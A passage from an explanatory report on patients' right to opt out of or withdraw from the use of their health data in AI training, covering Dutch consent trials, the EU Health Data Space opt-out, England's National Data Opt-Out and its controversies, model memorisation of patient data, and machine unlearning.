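| Born in the Netherlands | 74% | 8% | 18% | 92% |
| Born in Syria | 44% | 13% | 43% | 87% |
| Born in Turkey | 48% | 20% | 32% | 80% |
| Born in Morocco | 45% | 25% | 30% | 75% |

Counting silence as permission would almost eliminate the shortage of elderly patients in the dataset. It would also narrow the gap between people born in the Netherlands and those born in Morocco from 29 percentage points to 17. This calculation assumes that everyone who refused when the hospital asked would also have objected without being asked. In practice fewer would, so the dataset would include more people than the table shows, and some of them would have wanted to refuse but never got around to it.

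Opt-outs can also cluster by medical field. At Radboud, 17% of patients in the fertility department refused, about twice the overall rate. A hospital that trains an AI model for fertility treatment should check who is missing from that department's data, because a low hospital-wide opt-out rate could hide a serious gap.

### Disclosing data transactions

A privacy notice usually describes what an organisation may do with data. Another approach is to make organisations disclose what they have agreed to do with it. Crowson, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The need to develop health data transaction disclosure requirements*, an opinion article in The Lancet Digital Health. They contend that current rules do not adequately address transactions in which organisations share or sell health data, and they call for comprehensive regulation.

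Crowson and colleagues want a standard report on each transaction, explaining which data an organisation shares, who receives them and how this could affect patients' care or privacy. Patients should be able to find it on several platforms and in several languages. For the mammograms, a useful report might list 200,000 images with later diagnoses, name the company and describe the tumour detector it wants to sell. It could also give the price, which a patient may care about even if her privacy is safe.

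They also criticise systems that use patients' data in AI training unless patients opt out, because they think this may undermine informed consent, especially when the data sharing is opaque. The objection is strong when patients have never heard of the default, but weaker when staff have explained the choice, as in the Dutch opt-out plus group, where patients were as well informed as those who gave consent.

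Disclosure could help where consent rules do not apply. I-MED's patients in Australia had no consent right over their de-identified X-rays, but they would at least have learned about Harrison.ai if I-MED had been required to report the deal. Disclosure would also help doctors explain data sharing to patients. According to *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, hospitals, data brokers and other organisations often make undisclosed deals, and clinicians may not know the extent of the sharing themselves.

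A public report does not give anyone the right to refuse. As with other public notices, few patients will look for it. Its main readers would probably be journalists, patient groups and regulators, who can compare transactions and notice when a hospital breaks a promise. This scrutiny would be valuable even if most patients never read the reports.

### Other proposals for notifying patients

Many people want to know when their health data is used to train AI, even if they do not mind. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities* reports on a US survey of 199 people, in which 64% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, but 91% wanted to be notified. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that organisations should notify people even about uses they are unlikely to oppose.

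A British group of people with experience of mental illness helped write *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research*, guidelines on sharing such data with companies. The guidelines recommend that each organisation have a strategy for telling people how it uses health data, including any access by companies, and whom to contact. All staff who deal with patients should have basic training, and a smaller group should be able to answer detailed questions. These measures would have helped at AP-HP, where a quarter of the people surveyed did not know where to go to exercise their rights.

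Notices can also be shorter. *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data* recommends visuals and layered notices, which put the main points first and let people open the details. A first layer for the mammograms could fit in a text message saying that a company wants to use your 2016 scan to build a product and that you can reply to say no. The second layer could contain the legal basis, which few patients need in order to decide.

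Brückner and colleagues suggest notifying people regularly and offering tiered opt-outs, so that someone could refuse commercial AI development but allow public health monitoring. A single yes-or-no choice would force people to allow both uses or refuse both. However, the researchers warn that badly designed options can confuse people, who may make mistakes or skip the page. Two or three well-chosen options would probably work better than a long menu.

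### Is an opt-out fair?

The best argument for an opt-out is that it can keep datasets large and fairly complete while giving individuals some control. It also takes less staff time than informed consent. In the Dutch trial, staff spent an average of 1.7 minutes per patient on opt-out plus and 3.0 minutes on informed consent. For 200,000 patients, the difference would be more than 4,300 hours.

Some members of the public accept this compromise after considering it carefully. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a two-day citizens' jury that included people with cancer and carers. The jurors preferred an informed opt-out for anonymised data because they considered the study low-risk. They also wanted a health professional to explain it in a consultation, so their verdict does not support relying on a notice that patients don't read.

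Preferences also depend on how researchers ask. In the Dutch trial's questionnaire, 53% preferred informed consent and 31% opt-out plus. In later interviews with some of the same patients, opt-out plus was the most popular, at 37%, although about a third had no clear preference. Patients also tended to favour the procedure they had experienced. Many people seem to have no fixed view about consent procedures, so it is risky to base a national policy on a single survey.

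The main objection is that notice shifts work onto patients. They have to find the notice, understand it, decide whether it matters and complete a form, while the organisation that wants the data can wait. A person with records at five hospitals might have to do this five times. Illness or poor knowledge of the language makes it harder.

Organisations that need data also have little incentive to make objecting easy. In interviews for *The European Health Data Space*, one participant said, "You want people not even to think about opting out." The participant had a sound reason, since mass objections can make a dataset unrepresentative. But a notice designed to keep people from thinking about objecting is unlikely to satisfy the fourth CIOMS condition.

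Patients recognise how much a default can affect who is included. *Patient Partner Perspectives Regarding Ethically and Clinically Important Aspects of Trial Design* quotes a patient adviser who suggested telling people about a study and giving them a contact, without asking a yes-or-no question, because most people would then do nothing. *Citizen Views on an Opt-Out Approach to National Electronic Health Records* describes German focus groups in which one person recalled being counted as agreeing to something because they had forgotten to object.

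A default also determines whether data is shared for people who have not made up their minds. In a German telephone survey, *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism*, 43% of respondents were willing to share data from their electronic record for research, 23% were opposed, and the remaining third were undecided. Nearly all of the undecided would probably stay with the default, so their data would be shared under an opt-out but not under an opt-in. Neither outcome would show what they would choose after a proper explanation.

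Tschider (2021), in *AI's Legitimate Interest*, wants to abandon notice and consent for health AI. Developers usually do not know which data will be useful when they collect it, and the complexity or secrecy of a model makes it nearly impossible to disclose exactly how they use the data. Tschider would instead tighten health privacy law and permit further uses only after weighing the interests involved, giving priority to benefits for patients and the public.

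This would spare patients from having to assess a model, which they are badly placed to do, but a judgement about public benefit is only as trustworthy as the body that makes it. *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data* argues, more moderately, that notice and consent should not be the cornerstone of privacy protection, but that companies should still be open about uses that need no consent.

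For low-risk research, an opt-out with a short personal explanation seems fair, provided a committee has reviewed the project first. An opt-out is harder to justify for commercial AI training because many people who accept university research do not want companies to use their data, as the Australian consent portal showed. If a hospital uses one anyway, it should test the notice before relying on it. It could telephone a few hundred recipients at random and ask whether they had read the letter, what they thought it meant and whether they wanted to object. If most had never seen it, the hospital would need to notify people again before handing over the scans.

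## National opt-outs in Europe and England

It is harder for a national system than for a hospital to check whether patients saw a notice. A hospital can telephone a few hundred of them, but a national system covers tens of millions of people, most of whom never deal with the body that releases their records. From 2029, the European Health Data Space (EHDS) will give people across the EU a right to opt out. England has recorded patients' objections for over a decade, so it has more evidence about what makes people opt out.

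### How a company would apply for European records

The European Union set the rules for the EHDS in Regulation 2025/327. Each member state must name at least one health data access body, which decides who may use health data and obtains the data from hospitals, registries and other holders. From 2029, the company in the mammogram example could apply to this body instead of negotiating with the hospital:

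1. The company finds suitable mammograms in a public catalogue of datasets.
2. It submits an application that describes the project, the expected benefit, the data it needs and the people who would have access. One application can cover several countries.
3. The access body checks the application, normally within three months. The company must have a permitted purpose, relevant expertise, adequate safeguards and a legal basis under the GDPR, and it must need the data it asks for.
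4. If the application meets all the criteria, the body issues a data permit and requests the images from the hospitals.
5. The company trains its model in a secure processing environment, which only the people named in the permit can enter. The body reviews each download and releases only non-personal data.
6. The permit lasts as long as the project needs, up to ten years. The body can extend it once, by up to ten more years. The images have to be gone from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

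The regulation lists training and testing AI systems as a form of scientific research, if the research contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. The project must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals, but a company may profit from it. Nobody may use the data for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premiums. A company that does so, or tries to re-identify patients, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

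Access bodies should provide anonymised data unless the applicant shows that it would not be enough. An AI developer might argue that it needs pseudonymised images so that it can add each woman's later diagnoses. Step 5 is also harder for AI than for statistics, because the access body has to decide whether the trained model is non-personal.

Hospitals will have less say over who uses their data than they do now. Unlike the University of Michigan's committee, an access body does not have to check what patients agreed to when the hospital collected their data, although national law may require an ethics assessment. A hospital that withholds data to obstruct its use can face a penalty for each day of delay.

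The system starts in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Member states must have named their access bodies, and the European Commission must have set application templates and security requirements |
| March 2029 | Permits and the opt-out begin for most kinds of data, including health records and scans |
| March 2031 | The system adds genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on influences such as income and environment |
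| By March 2033 | The Commission evaluates how the opt-out works and how it affects research |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network |

### The Article 71 opt-out

The Commission's original proposal contained no opt-out. According to the interview study *The European Health Data Space*, the Commission was worried about the cost of relying on consent. After intense criticism, the final regulation included a right to opt out in Article 71. People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse their decision later. This is simpler than the GDPR's right to object, which requires a reason related to the person's situation and which an organisation can sometimes override.

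Member states have to build the opt-out systems themselves. TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps them prepare, published non-binding advice in *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026).

The opt-out's main limit is that it affects only permits issued afterwards. Suppose the access body gives the company a ten-year permit on 1 June 2029 and the woman opts out on 2 June. The company can use her mammogram until 2039, and perhaps until 2049 if the body extends the permit. If she had opted out on 31 May, the body would have had to exclude her mammogram.

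Misek and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that if people could leave a dataset halfway through a project, other researchers could not repeat the analysis to check it. This is a good reason to keep a fixed copy of the data behind a published result, but a weaker one to let a company train new versions of its model on the woman's image for another ten years. Article 71 does not specify whether the body must check for new opt-outs when it extends or amends a permit. Requiring this check would be a sensible compromise.

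Delays in recording an opt-out could also deprive people of their choice. The guideline treats an opt-out as effective once it is in the official system, and accepts that the system might update only once a day. A paper form could be in the post for a week, and the access body could issue a permit in that time. The guideline suggests opening the opt-out before the first applications, perhaps by a month. That seems short, given how few patients in Paris had heard of their hospital group's data warehouse after nine years.

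### What the European opt-out does not reach

An opt-out in one member state has no effect in another. A woman who lives in Belgium but had her mammogram in France has to opt out in France. Someone who has received care in four countries may need four opt-outs, possibly in four languages. Misek and colleagues recommend warning people about this and suggest that countries translate their websites, but they leave any closer coordination for later.

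The opt-out also covers only uses of data under the EHDS. A hospital could still give the woman's scan to researchers under a national research law, and a cancer registry could still use her data under its own rules. She would have to object to these uses separately, if the law allows it. Few patients will know which law a project relies on, so many could reasonably think they have opted out of everything.

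Her opt-out also does not apply to data that a hospital anonymised before she opted out. But under the guideline, anonymising a record counts as using personal data, so an access body cannot anonymise her mammogram for a new EHDS project after she has opted out.

Finally, a member state can pass a law that makes opted-out data available in limited cases. The applicant must be a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation that performs such tasks or works for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research "for important reasons of public interest". It must also justify its request and be unable to get equivalent data elsewhere in time. The company could not use this exception to develop a tumour detector for sale on its own initiative, but it might qualify if a health ministry commissioned the detector for a screening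 programme.

The guideline gives some thought to changes in the person:

- **Growing up:** The parents' choice continues after the child becomes an adult. Countries may send the new adult a message explaining how to change it.
- **Losing capacity:** Countries may let people record in advance what they would want if they could no longer decide.
- **Death:** An opt-out should remain in force, although national law may need to settle this.
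- **Opting back in:** New permits can cover the person's whole record, including data from the years when the opt-out applied.

The last rule could surprise people. Someone might opt out during treatment for depression and opt back in ten years later, assuming that the records from that period would stay private. The website should explain the rule before users confirm their decision.

### Experts, patient advocates and granular choices

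*The European Health Data Space* draws on 2024 interviews with 27 experts in 23 European countries. Many welcomed the opt-out as a way to respect people's rights, but its effect depends on the country. It gives patients less control in countries where researchers have usually asked for consent, and a new right in countries where authorities have long used some data without asking.

The experts interviewed disagreed about how much to publicize the opt-out. Some wanted every citizen to receive a letter, while others worried that too much attention would cause a surge in objections. One described a country where doctors had campaigned against an electronic record system and more people than expected opted out. Two-thirds of the experts worked for national health institutes or health data agencies, so the study mostly reflects the views of people who might run the system or depend on it.

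*Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), a position paper from the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC, presents recommendations from patient advocates, who put more emphasis on choice. They want people to be able to refuse some purposes, types of data or types of organisation, and to allow use inside the EU but not elsewhere. They would limit these options to a few broad categories, and they also suggest periodic reminders.

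The regulation neither requires nor prohibits such choices, so whether the woman can say yes to universities and no to companies will depend on where she had her mammogram. Misek and colleagues recommend that countries offering such choices keep to a few meaningful levels, because each extra option makes the system harder to run and understand. The choice between universities and companies would be worth the added complexity, since patients in earlier studies cared most clearly about that distinction.

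The advocates also want stronger protection for data that exist only because people consented to their collection. They would require re-consent or anonymisation before secondary use under the EHDS. This would stop a biobank from supplying volunteers' identifiable data on terms other than those it promised them. It would also exclude people who never answer the request for re-consent. A narrower rule could require re-consent only when the new use goes beyond what the original consent form allowed.

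None of these options will help people who misunderstand the default. Portugal's health ministry IT agency, SPMS (2025), says in a leaflet that citizens' data may be used "with their consent", and then mentions a way to opt out. A reader could easily conclude that doing nothing will keep their data out of research, when it will allow the data to be used.

### How England's opt-outs work

The National Data Opt-Out has been available in England since 2018. When a patient opts out, the health service records her choice against her NHS number in a central system called the Spine. Her choice stays there unless she changes it, even after her death, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*. Organisations that want to use confidential patient information for research or planning must check this system and leave out anyone who has opted out. The UK Health Security Agency, for example, checks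 NHS numbers through a secure messaging service, according to its *Approval standards and guidelines*.

Patients can also ask their GP practice for a "type 1" opt-out, which stops the practice from sharing their data for anything except their own care. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, CPRD, a research database of GP records, receives no new data on a patient after either kind of opt-out. The answer does not mention deleting the data that CPRD already has, so the database may still hold the patient's record up to the opt-out.

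The National Data Opt-Out has large exceptions. It does not override a patient's explicit consent to a particular study. The government said in February 2026 that it also does not apply when the data use supports direct care, when the law requires the use or when the data are anonymised (petition reply reproduced in repetition.me, 2026). A hospital could therefore anonymise the mammogram and give it to a company even if the woman had opted out. In the EU, an access body could not do this for a new EHDS project.

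In November 2024, NHS England reported 3,619,104 opt-outs and a rate of 5.40% of patients registered with a GP. At that rate, the count would require 67 million registered patients, more than England's population. The count probably includes people who have died, while the rate excludes them. NHS England's dashboard, described in *National data opt-out open data*, excludes dead patients from both figures.

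### care.data and the 2021 GP data collection

Most of these objections followed two attempts to collect GP records centrally. The first, care.data, would have combined those records with hospital data for research and planning. NHS England sent leaflets to households in early 2014, but in a BBC poll fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving one. Doctors and privacy campaigners objected, and NHS England paused the scheme within weeks. The government abandoned it in 2016.

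At that time patients could choose between two opt-outs, defined in NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*. Type 1 kept data inside the GP practice. Type 2 stopped the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the national body that held the data, from sharing them for purposes beyond the patient's care. By 2016, about 1.2 million people had a type 2 opt-out, but the centre had failed to apply about 700,000 of these objections to the data it was sharing. These patients had followed the official procedure and had no easy way to discover that their data were still being shared.

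In 2018 the health service converted type 2 opt-outs into National Data Opt-Outs, so people who had objected because of care.data did not have to object again. This was fair, because the change in rules was unlikely to have removed their reasons for refusing.

The second attempt began in 2021, when NHS Digital announced the General Practice Data for Planning and Research scheme. The agency planned to start collecting records within weeks, and campaigners urged patients to opt out. More than 107,000 people did so in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, as Kelly reported in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. NHS Digital delayed the scheme, and ministers then promised not to start it until it met conditions that included a secure research environment and a way to delete uploaded data if a patient later opted out.

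| Period | What happened | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | care.data fails | About 1.2 million type 2 opt-outs in total |
| May 2021 | Campaign against the GP data collection begins | More than 107,000 new |
| June 2021 | The campaign reaches national news | Nearly 1.3 million new |
| 2023 | Announcement of the Federated Data Platform | About 20,000 new |
| November 2024 | No particular event | 3,619,104 in total |
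| Around May to August 2026 | Controversy over Palantir | About 60,000 new |

People opted out in bursts, which suggests that they respond more to news about a particular scheme than to a settings page that is always available. Few seem to opt back in. The 2021 collection never went ahead as planned, yet the national opt-out rate was still above 5% more than three years later. Some people may have wanted a permanent opt-out, and others may have forgotten they had one.

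### Foresight

The AI model Foresight was a test case for what the opt-out means for AI. It uses a patient's medical history to predict what will happen to them next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained an earlier version on the records of about 811,000 patients from two London NHS trusts and a US hospital. In May 2025 they announced a national version, trained on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England.

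The researchers hoped to predict events such as heart attacks and hospital admissions early enough to prevent some of them. A dataset of almost the whole population would include ethnic minorities and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often leave out. They based the model on Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, but ran it inside NHS England's secure environment, so Meta did not receive the records. During the pilot, they could use the model only for research related to COVID-19.

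Critics doubted that such detailed histories could be anonymous. New Scientist quoted Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, as saying that building powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy was still an unsolved problem. NHS England held that the training data were anonymised and that data protection law therefore did not apply. On this view, patients had no right to object, and nobody could remove one person's records from the model after training. medConfidential argued that the model almost certainly contained patient data and that patients should control how those data were used.

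A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners also complained that nobody had told it that records GP practices had supplied for COVID-19 research would train an AI model. GPs are legally responsible for the data they hold, but without this information they could not have warned their patients. NHS England paused the project in mid-2025 while it looked into these concerns.

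The secure environment did protect patients' records, and there was no evidence that anyone had leaked one. But it did not resolve the GPs' objection, because a model that can predict many diseases is a much broader project than most people would expect from "COVID-19 research", even if researchers at first use it only for that purpose. If NHS England had announced the project to GPs and patients before training began, it could have found out whether they accepted the model as COVID-19 research while it could still leave people out of the training data.

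### Palantir and the 2026 opt-outs

The Federated Data Platform is software that lets NHS organisations combine and use their data, for example to plan operations. Palantir, a US company known for its work for armies and intelligence agencies, builds it under a £330 million contract. Health Innovation Minister James Frith wrote to the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee about the platform in August 2026, and the committee published his letter, *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026), in September.

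Frith reported about 60,000 additional opt-outs in four months and attributed them to increased media interest. He was also concerned that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data. Stanciuc (2026) reported the letter under the headline *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, which is a stronger causal claim than Frith made. The increase is plausible evidence of mistrust, but the national figures do not record why people opt out.

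The rise is small by past standards, at about 0.1% of England's population. More than 20 times as many people opted out in June 2021 alone. Frith's comparison overstates the 2021 jump because he put the national rate before that scheme at below 1%, when the 1.2 million type 2 opt-outs from 2016 already represented about 2% of the population.

People who opted out because of Palantir may not have achieved what they wanted. The health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed in a written answer in April that the National Data Opt-Out did not currently apply to the platform (*NHS*, 2026). The government says this is because every use on the platform falls under one of the opt-out's exceptions. A patient who opts out to avoid Palantir therefore still has her data on the platform, but it is removed from many university studies, which she may have been happy to support.

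NHS England has not explained this clearly. In 2023 its website answered "No" to the question of whether patients could opt out of the platform. It later replaced this with a statement that the opt-out "will always be respected", according to a parliamentary question that Markham (2023) answered in *NHS England*. Both statements can be true because the opt-out does not apply to any current use of the platform, but a patient who read only the second would probably expect opting out to have some effect.

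NHS England gave the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patients' data, incorrect information about who could see data on the platform. Preet Kaur Gill, the minister at the time, apologised in June for what she called a documentation error that had not weakened the platform's safeguards (Digital Health, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026). In July, NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable data (Stan, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, 2026).

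So many people then wrote to the National Data Guardian that she said she could not reply to them individually (Byrne, *National Data Guardian statement on NHS Federated Data Platform data access*, 2026). By the end of September, 44,000 people had filed objections to the platform under data protection law (Stanciuc, *Palantir NHS data platform*, 2026). These objections apply to the platform itself, but NHS England can refuse one if it has strong enough grounds. The parliamentary committee wants the government to leave the contract at a break point in February 2027 (Health Tech World, *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*).

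### Do opt-outs damage research?

Drug companies and research organisations warned during the EHDS negotiations that opt-outs would make data less complete. Misek and colleagues agree that opt-outs can introduce bias. medConfidential (2026) disputes this for England, saying the best evidence is that opt-outs have no material effect there. It criticises data users who claim that losing 3% or 5% of patients irrecoverably damages research.

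The dispute is about who opts out. If 50,000 people left a dataset of one million at random, the margin of error for estimates from the remaining 950,000 would be less than 3% wider, which would matter to hardly any AI project.

Suppose that 20,000 of the million have a stigmatised illness and one in five of them opts out, making up 4,000 of the 50,000 opt-outs. The dataset would contain 16,000 cases among 950,000 people, or 1.7% instead of 2%. A model trained on these data would underestimate how common the illness is, and adding more records with the same pattern would not correct this. An overall opt-out rate of 5% is therefore compatible with both sides' claims.

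Researchers can check for some of these gaps. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, 2024) analysed official figures by age, sex, region and GP practice, and linked each practice to the level of deprivation in its area. But national figures do not include diagnoses, so researchers could not use them to find the gap in this example. The health service could publish opt-out rates for patients with particular conditions, as long as the groups were large enough to protect patients' privacy.

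The timing of opt-outs could also distort results. A study that followed patients through the summer of 2021 might have lost more than a million of them within weeks. If the researchers did not account for this, they could mistake the sudden fall in diagnoses for an improvement in public health.

It is also unclear how many objectors oppose research. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident in the NHS's data protections, compared with 52% on average. They were also more supportive than average of using patient data to develop digital tools. Many may simply want control over who uses their data. If so, letting them decide separately about use by companies might keep some of them in university research.

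These survey results should be treated with caution. The tracker also found that 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their own data had opted out. If that were true of the whole population, the official English opt-out rate of 5.40% would mean that at most about 13% of people were comfortable with the use of their data. It seems more likely that many respondents had confused the opt-out with another setting. Women also reported opting out less than men, although the official statistics show the opposite.

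### When people or governments change their minds

The table compares the two systems, using the woman's mammogram as the example.

| What changes | European Health Data Space | England |
|---|---|---|
| She opts out | New permits in that country exclude her identifiable data | Later uses of her confidential information for research and planning exclude her, apart from the exceptions |
| A project already has her data | It can keep using them until its permit ends | It can generally keep them, but may receive nothing new |
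| She opts back in | New permits can cover her whole record | Later projects can include her |
| A government wants data from people who opted out | It needs a national law within the limits of Article 71 | It can change the policy, or rely on an exception such as direct care |

Both systems apply opt-outs only going forward. The European rule is clearer, because anyone can compare the date of an opt-out with the date of a permit, but it can also bind people for longer. An English patient who opts out stops supplying new data to a database such as CPRD, while a European permit may allow a company to use the data it covers for up to twenty years after a patient objects.

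The European opt-out protects patients better than England's when a government changes its policy. No single country can abolish the Article 71 opt-out, and a country must tell the Commission about any exception it creates. Data protection authorities can fine organisations that ignore the opt-out. England's National Data Opt-Out is a government policy rather than a right in an Act of Parliament, and ministers can also direct NHS England to collect data. This lets them act faster, but patients have to trust that the terms will not change after they choose.

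England's opt-outs may soon change. The government said in February 2026 that public engagement was shaping reforms. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) presents recommendations from one such exercise, but these are not official policy. A reformed system could offer separate choices about research, planning and commercial use. The health service would then have to decide how to interpret the existing 3.6 million opt-outs. It would be safest to treat them as refusals of every option until people say otherwise, because this would follow the precedent of 2018.

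In its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, the government promised a single patient record that would combine each patient's information from GPs, hospitals and other services, and that patients could see in the NHS App from 2028. It also promised legislation. Frith warned in his letter that the plan's benefits may not be achieved if patients stop sharing their data. But the National Data Opt-Out does not cover direct care, so opting out would not keep a patient's data out of a record that doctors use for treatment.

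The Health Bill should state whether anyone may use the combined records to train AI, and whether existing opt-outs would apply. If the bill leaves this to later policy, a woman who accepts the single record so her doctors can see her mammogram could find a few years later that a minister has given companies access to it.

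## Withdrawal after a model has been trained

The national opt-outs in Europe and England apply only to later uses of data, so they do not change a model that a company has already trained. Withdrawing consent has a similar limit. Suppose the woman in the mammogram example lets companies use her scan in 2026, and a company finishes training a tumour detector on 200,000 images in 2027. The table shows what withdrawing her consent could achieve at different stages.

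| When she withdraws | What can still happen | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital releases the images | The hospital leaves hers out | Only her own medical record |
| After the company receives a copy | The company deletes the copy and does not train on it | Any backups or further copies that nobody tracked |
| After training | The company deletes the image and leaves it out of later training | The finished model |
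| After the company sells the model or others build on it | The company replaces the model and asks its customers to do the same | Copies that customers keep, and other models derived from it |

Withdrawing after training is still worthwhile, because once the company deletes an image, hackers cannot steal it and the company cannot use it for another product.

### What the law requires

Under the GDPR, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the company's training of its model in 2027 remains lawful. Once the woman withdraws, the company can no longer rely on her consent, and she can ask it to erase her image unless it has another legal basis for processing it. The company can refuse if erasure would seriously impair scientific research. If it had relied on legitimate interest and a national research law from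 the start, she would have no consent to withdraw and would have to object to the processing instead.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not specify what an organisation should do when someone withdraws consent after their data have been used to train a model. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* that it is legally untested whether the right to erasure covers a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

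International guidelines don't settle this either. The Declaration of Taipei lets people withdraw their identifiable data from a health database at any time, but the withdrawal applies only to future use. The Council of Europe recommendation that WHO cites calls for researchers to destroy or anonymise the data of someone who withdraws, without compromising the scientific validity of the research. Anonymising does little for a woman who objects to helping a company, because the company could keep using her scan and she could no longer ask it to stop.

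Withdrawal is mainly a way to handle changes in the person. Porter and colleagues give the example of young people who want to "reset" their data when they move from children's to adult services. People can also withdraw because of a new use of their data or a new law, but only if they hear about it.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB addressed part of the legal uncertainty in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and told regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of both of these events is insignificant, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

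- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

A detector that outputs only "tumour" or "no tumour" should pass this test more easily than a model that writes medical reports or generates mammograms. The developer needs documents and test results to support its claim that the model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to the model, and the woman has no right to have anything in it erased. Otherwise, her rights may extend to the model. The model's status could also change, because a model that resists every known attack in 2027 may be vulnerable to attacks known by 2032.

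The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. A regulator can order the developer to erase the data it should not have used. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. But if the model is anonymous, the EDPB says the earlier breach should not affect the developer's later use of it. This rewards good privacy engineering, but it can also let a company keep a product it built by breaking the law.

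### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as part of settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

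In a 2022 settlement involving health data, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete data that it had illegally collected from children under 13 through its weight-loss app Kurbo, without proper parental consent. The company also had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data and pay $1.5 million.

These orders deal with data that companies obtained or kept improperly. They would not help the woman, because her consent was valid when the company trained its model. The FTC also has little authority over non-profit hospitals. Even so, a company that could lose a whole model has good reason to keep records of where its training data came from and what people agreed to.

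### What models remember about patients

Models can memorise parts of their training data as well as learn general patterns. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a language model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system to diagnose diseases, deliberately leaving the identifiers in. When they prompted the model with text from the records, its 10,000 responses reproduced 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these would not identify a patient, since the names can include doctors' names.

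Removing identifiers first would prevent much of this, but not all. Li and colleagues manually checked 200 responses that overlapped with the original records and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family.

The risk seems much lower in some other models. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model on coded records of 228,508 patients to predict what would happen to them next. It is difficult to tell whether such a model has memorised a patient's diabetes or inferred it from her prescriptions, so they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict this label, so a model that recovered it must have memorised something about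 that patient.

The model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A second model, deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, scored 1.000. In another test, the main model revealed a depression diagnosis no more often for patients it had trained on than for similar patients it had not. These attacks may therefore pose little risk to the average patient in the training data of a large, carefully trained model.

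Averages can hide patients who are at greater risk. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar model. The model revealed almost nothing when given only a patient's age, but more when given part of the patient's history. In one case, a 48-year-old's short record mentioned little except falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. That could be memorisation or a crude generalisation. The paper recommends extra checks for patients with rare diagnoses and those over 85, who are easier to identify if their data leaks.

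Image generators can be much worse, reproducing patients' scans from their training data. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained generators on CT, MRI and X-ray datasets and had each one produce as many synthetic images as it had trained on. On average, 37.2% of the training images reappeared as copies or near-copies, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of a real patient's scan. The training sets were small (242 to 10,000 images), and larger sets reduced the copying. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) found that other types of generator also copied scans, but their images were of lower quality and the copies were harder to recognise.

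### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning* distinguishes exact methods, which retrain at least part of the model, from approximate ones, which adjust the existing model.

The simplest exact method is to delete the woman's image and retrain the whole model from the beginning. This gives the strongest assurance, but Porter and colleagues say it can take days or weeks of computing. The company would then have to check that the new detector is as safe as the old one and install it at every hospital that uses the old one.

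A method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) reduces the amount of retraining:

1. The developer randomly divides the training images into groups called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the images in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To assess a new patient's scan, the system combines the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote.
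4. When someone withdraws, the developer finds the shard that contains her image, goes back to the copy saved before her slice and retrains from there without her.

With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal affects only 5% of the system. But if 50 people withdraw, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the developer would have to retrain about 92% of the shards (18 or 19 of the 20). The next table shows the retraining work as a share of one full retraining, ignoring the reduction from slices.

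| Random withdrawals | Shards affected, on average | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% | 50% |
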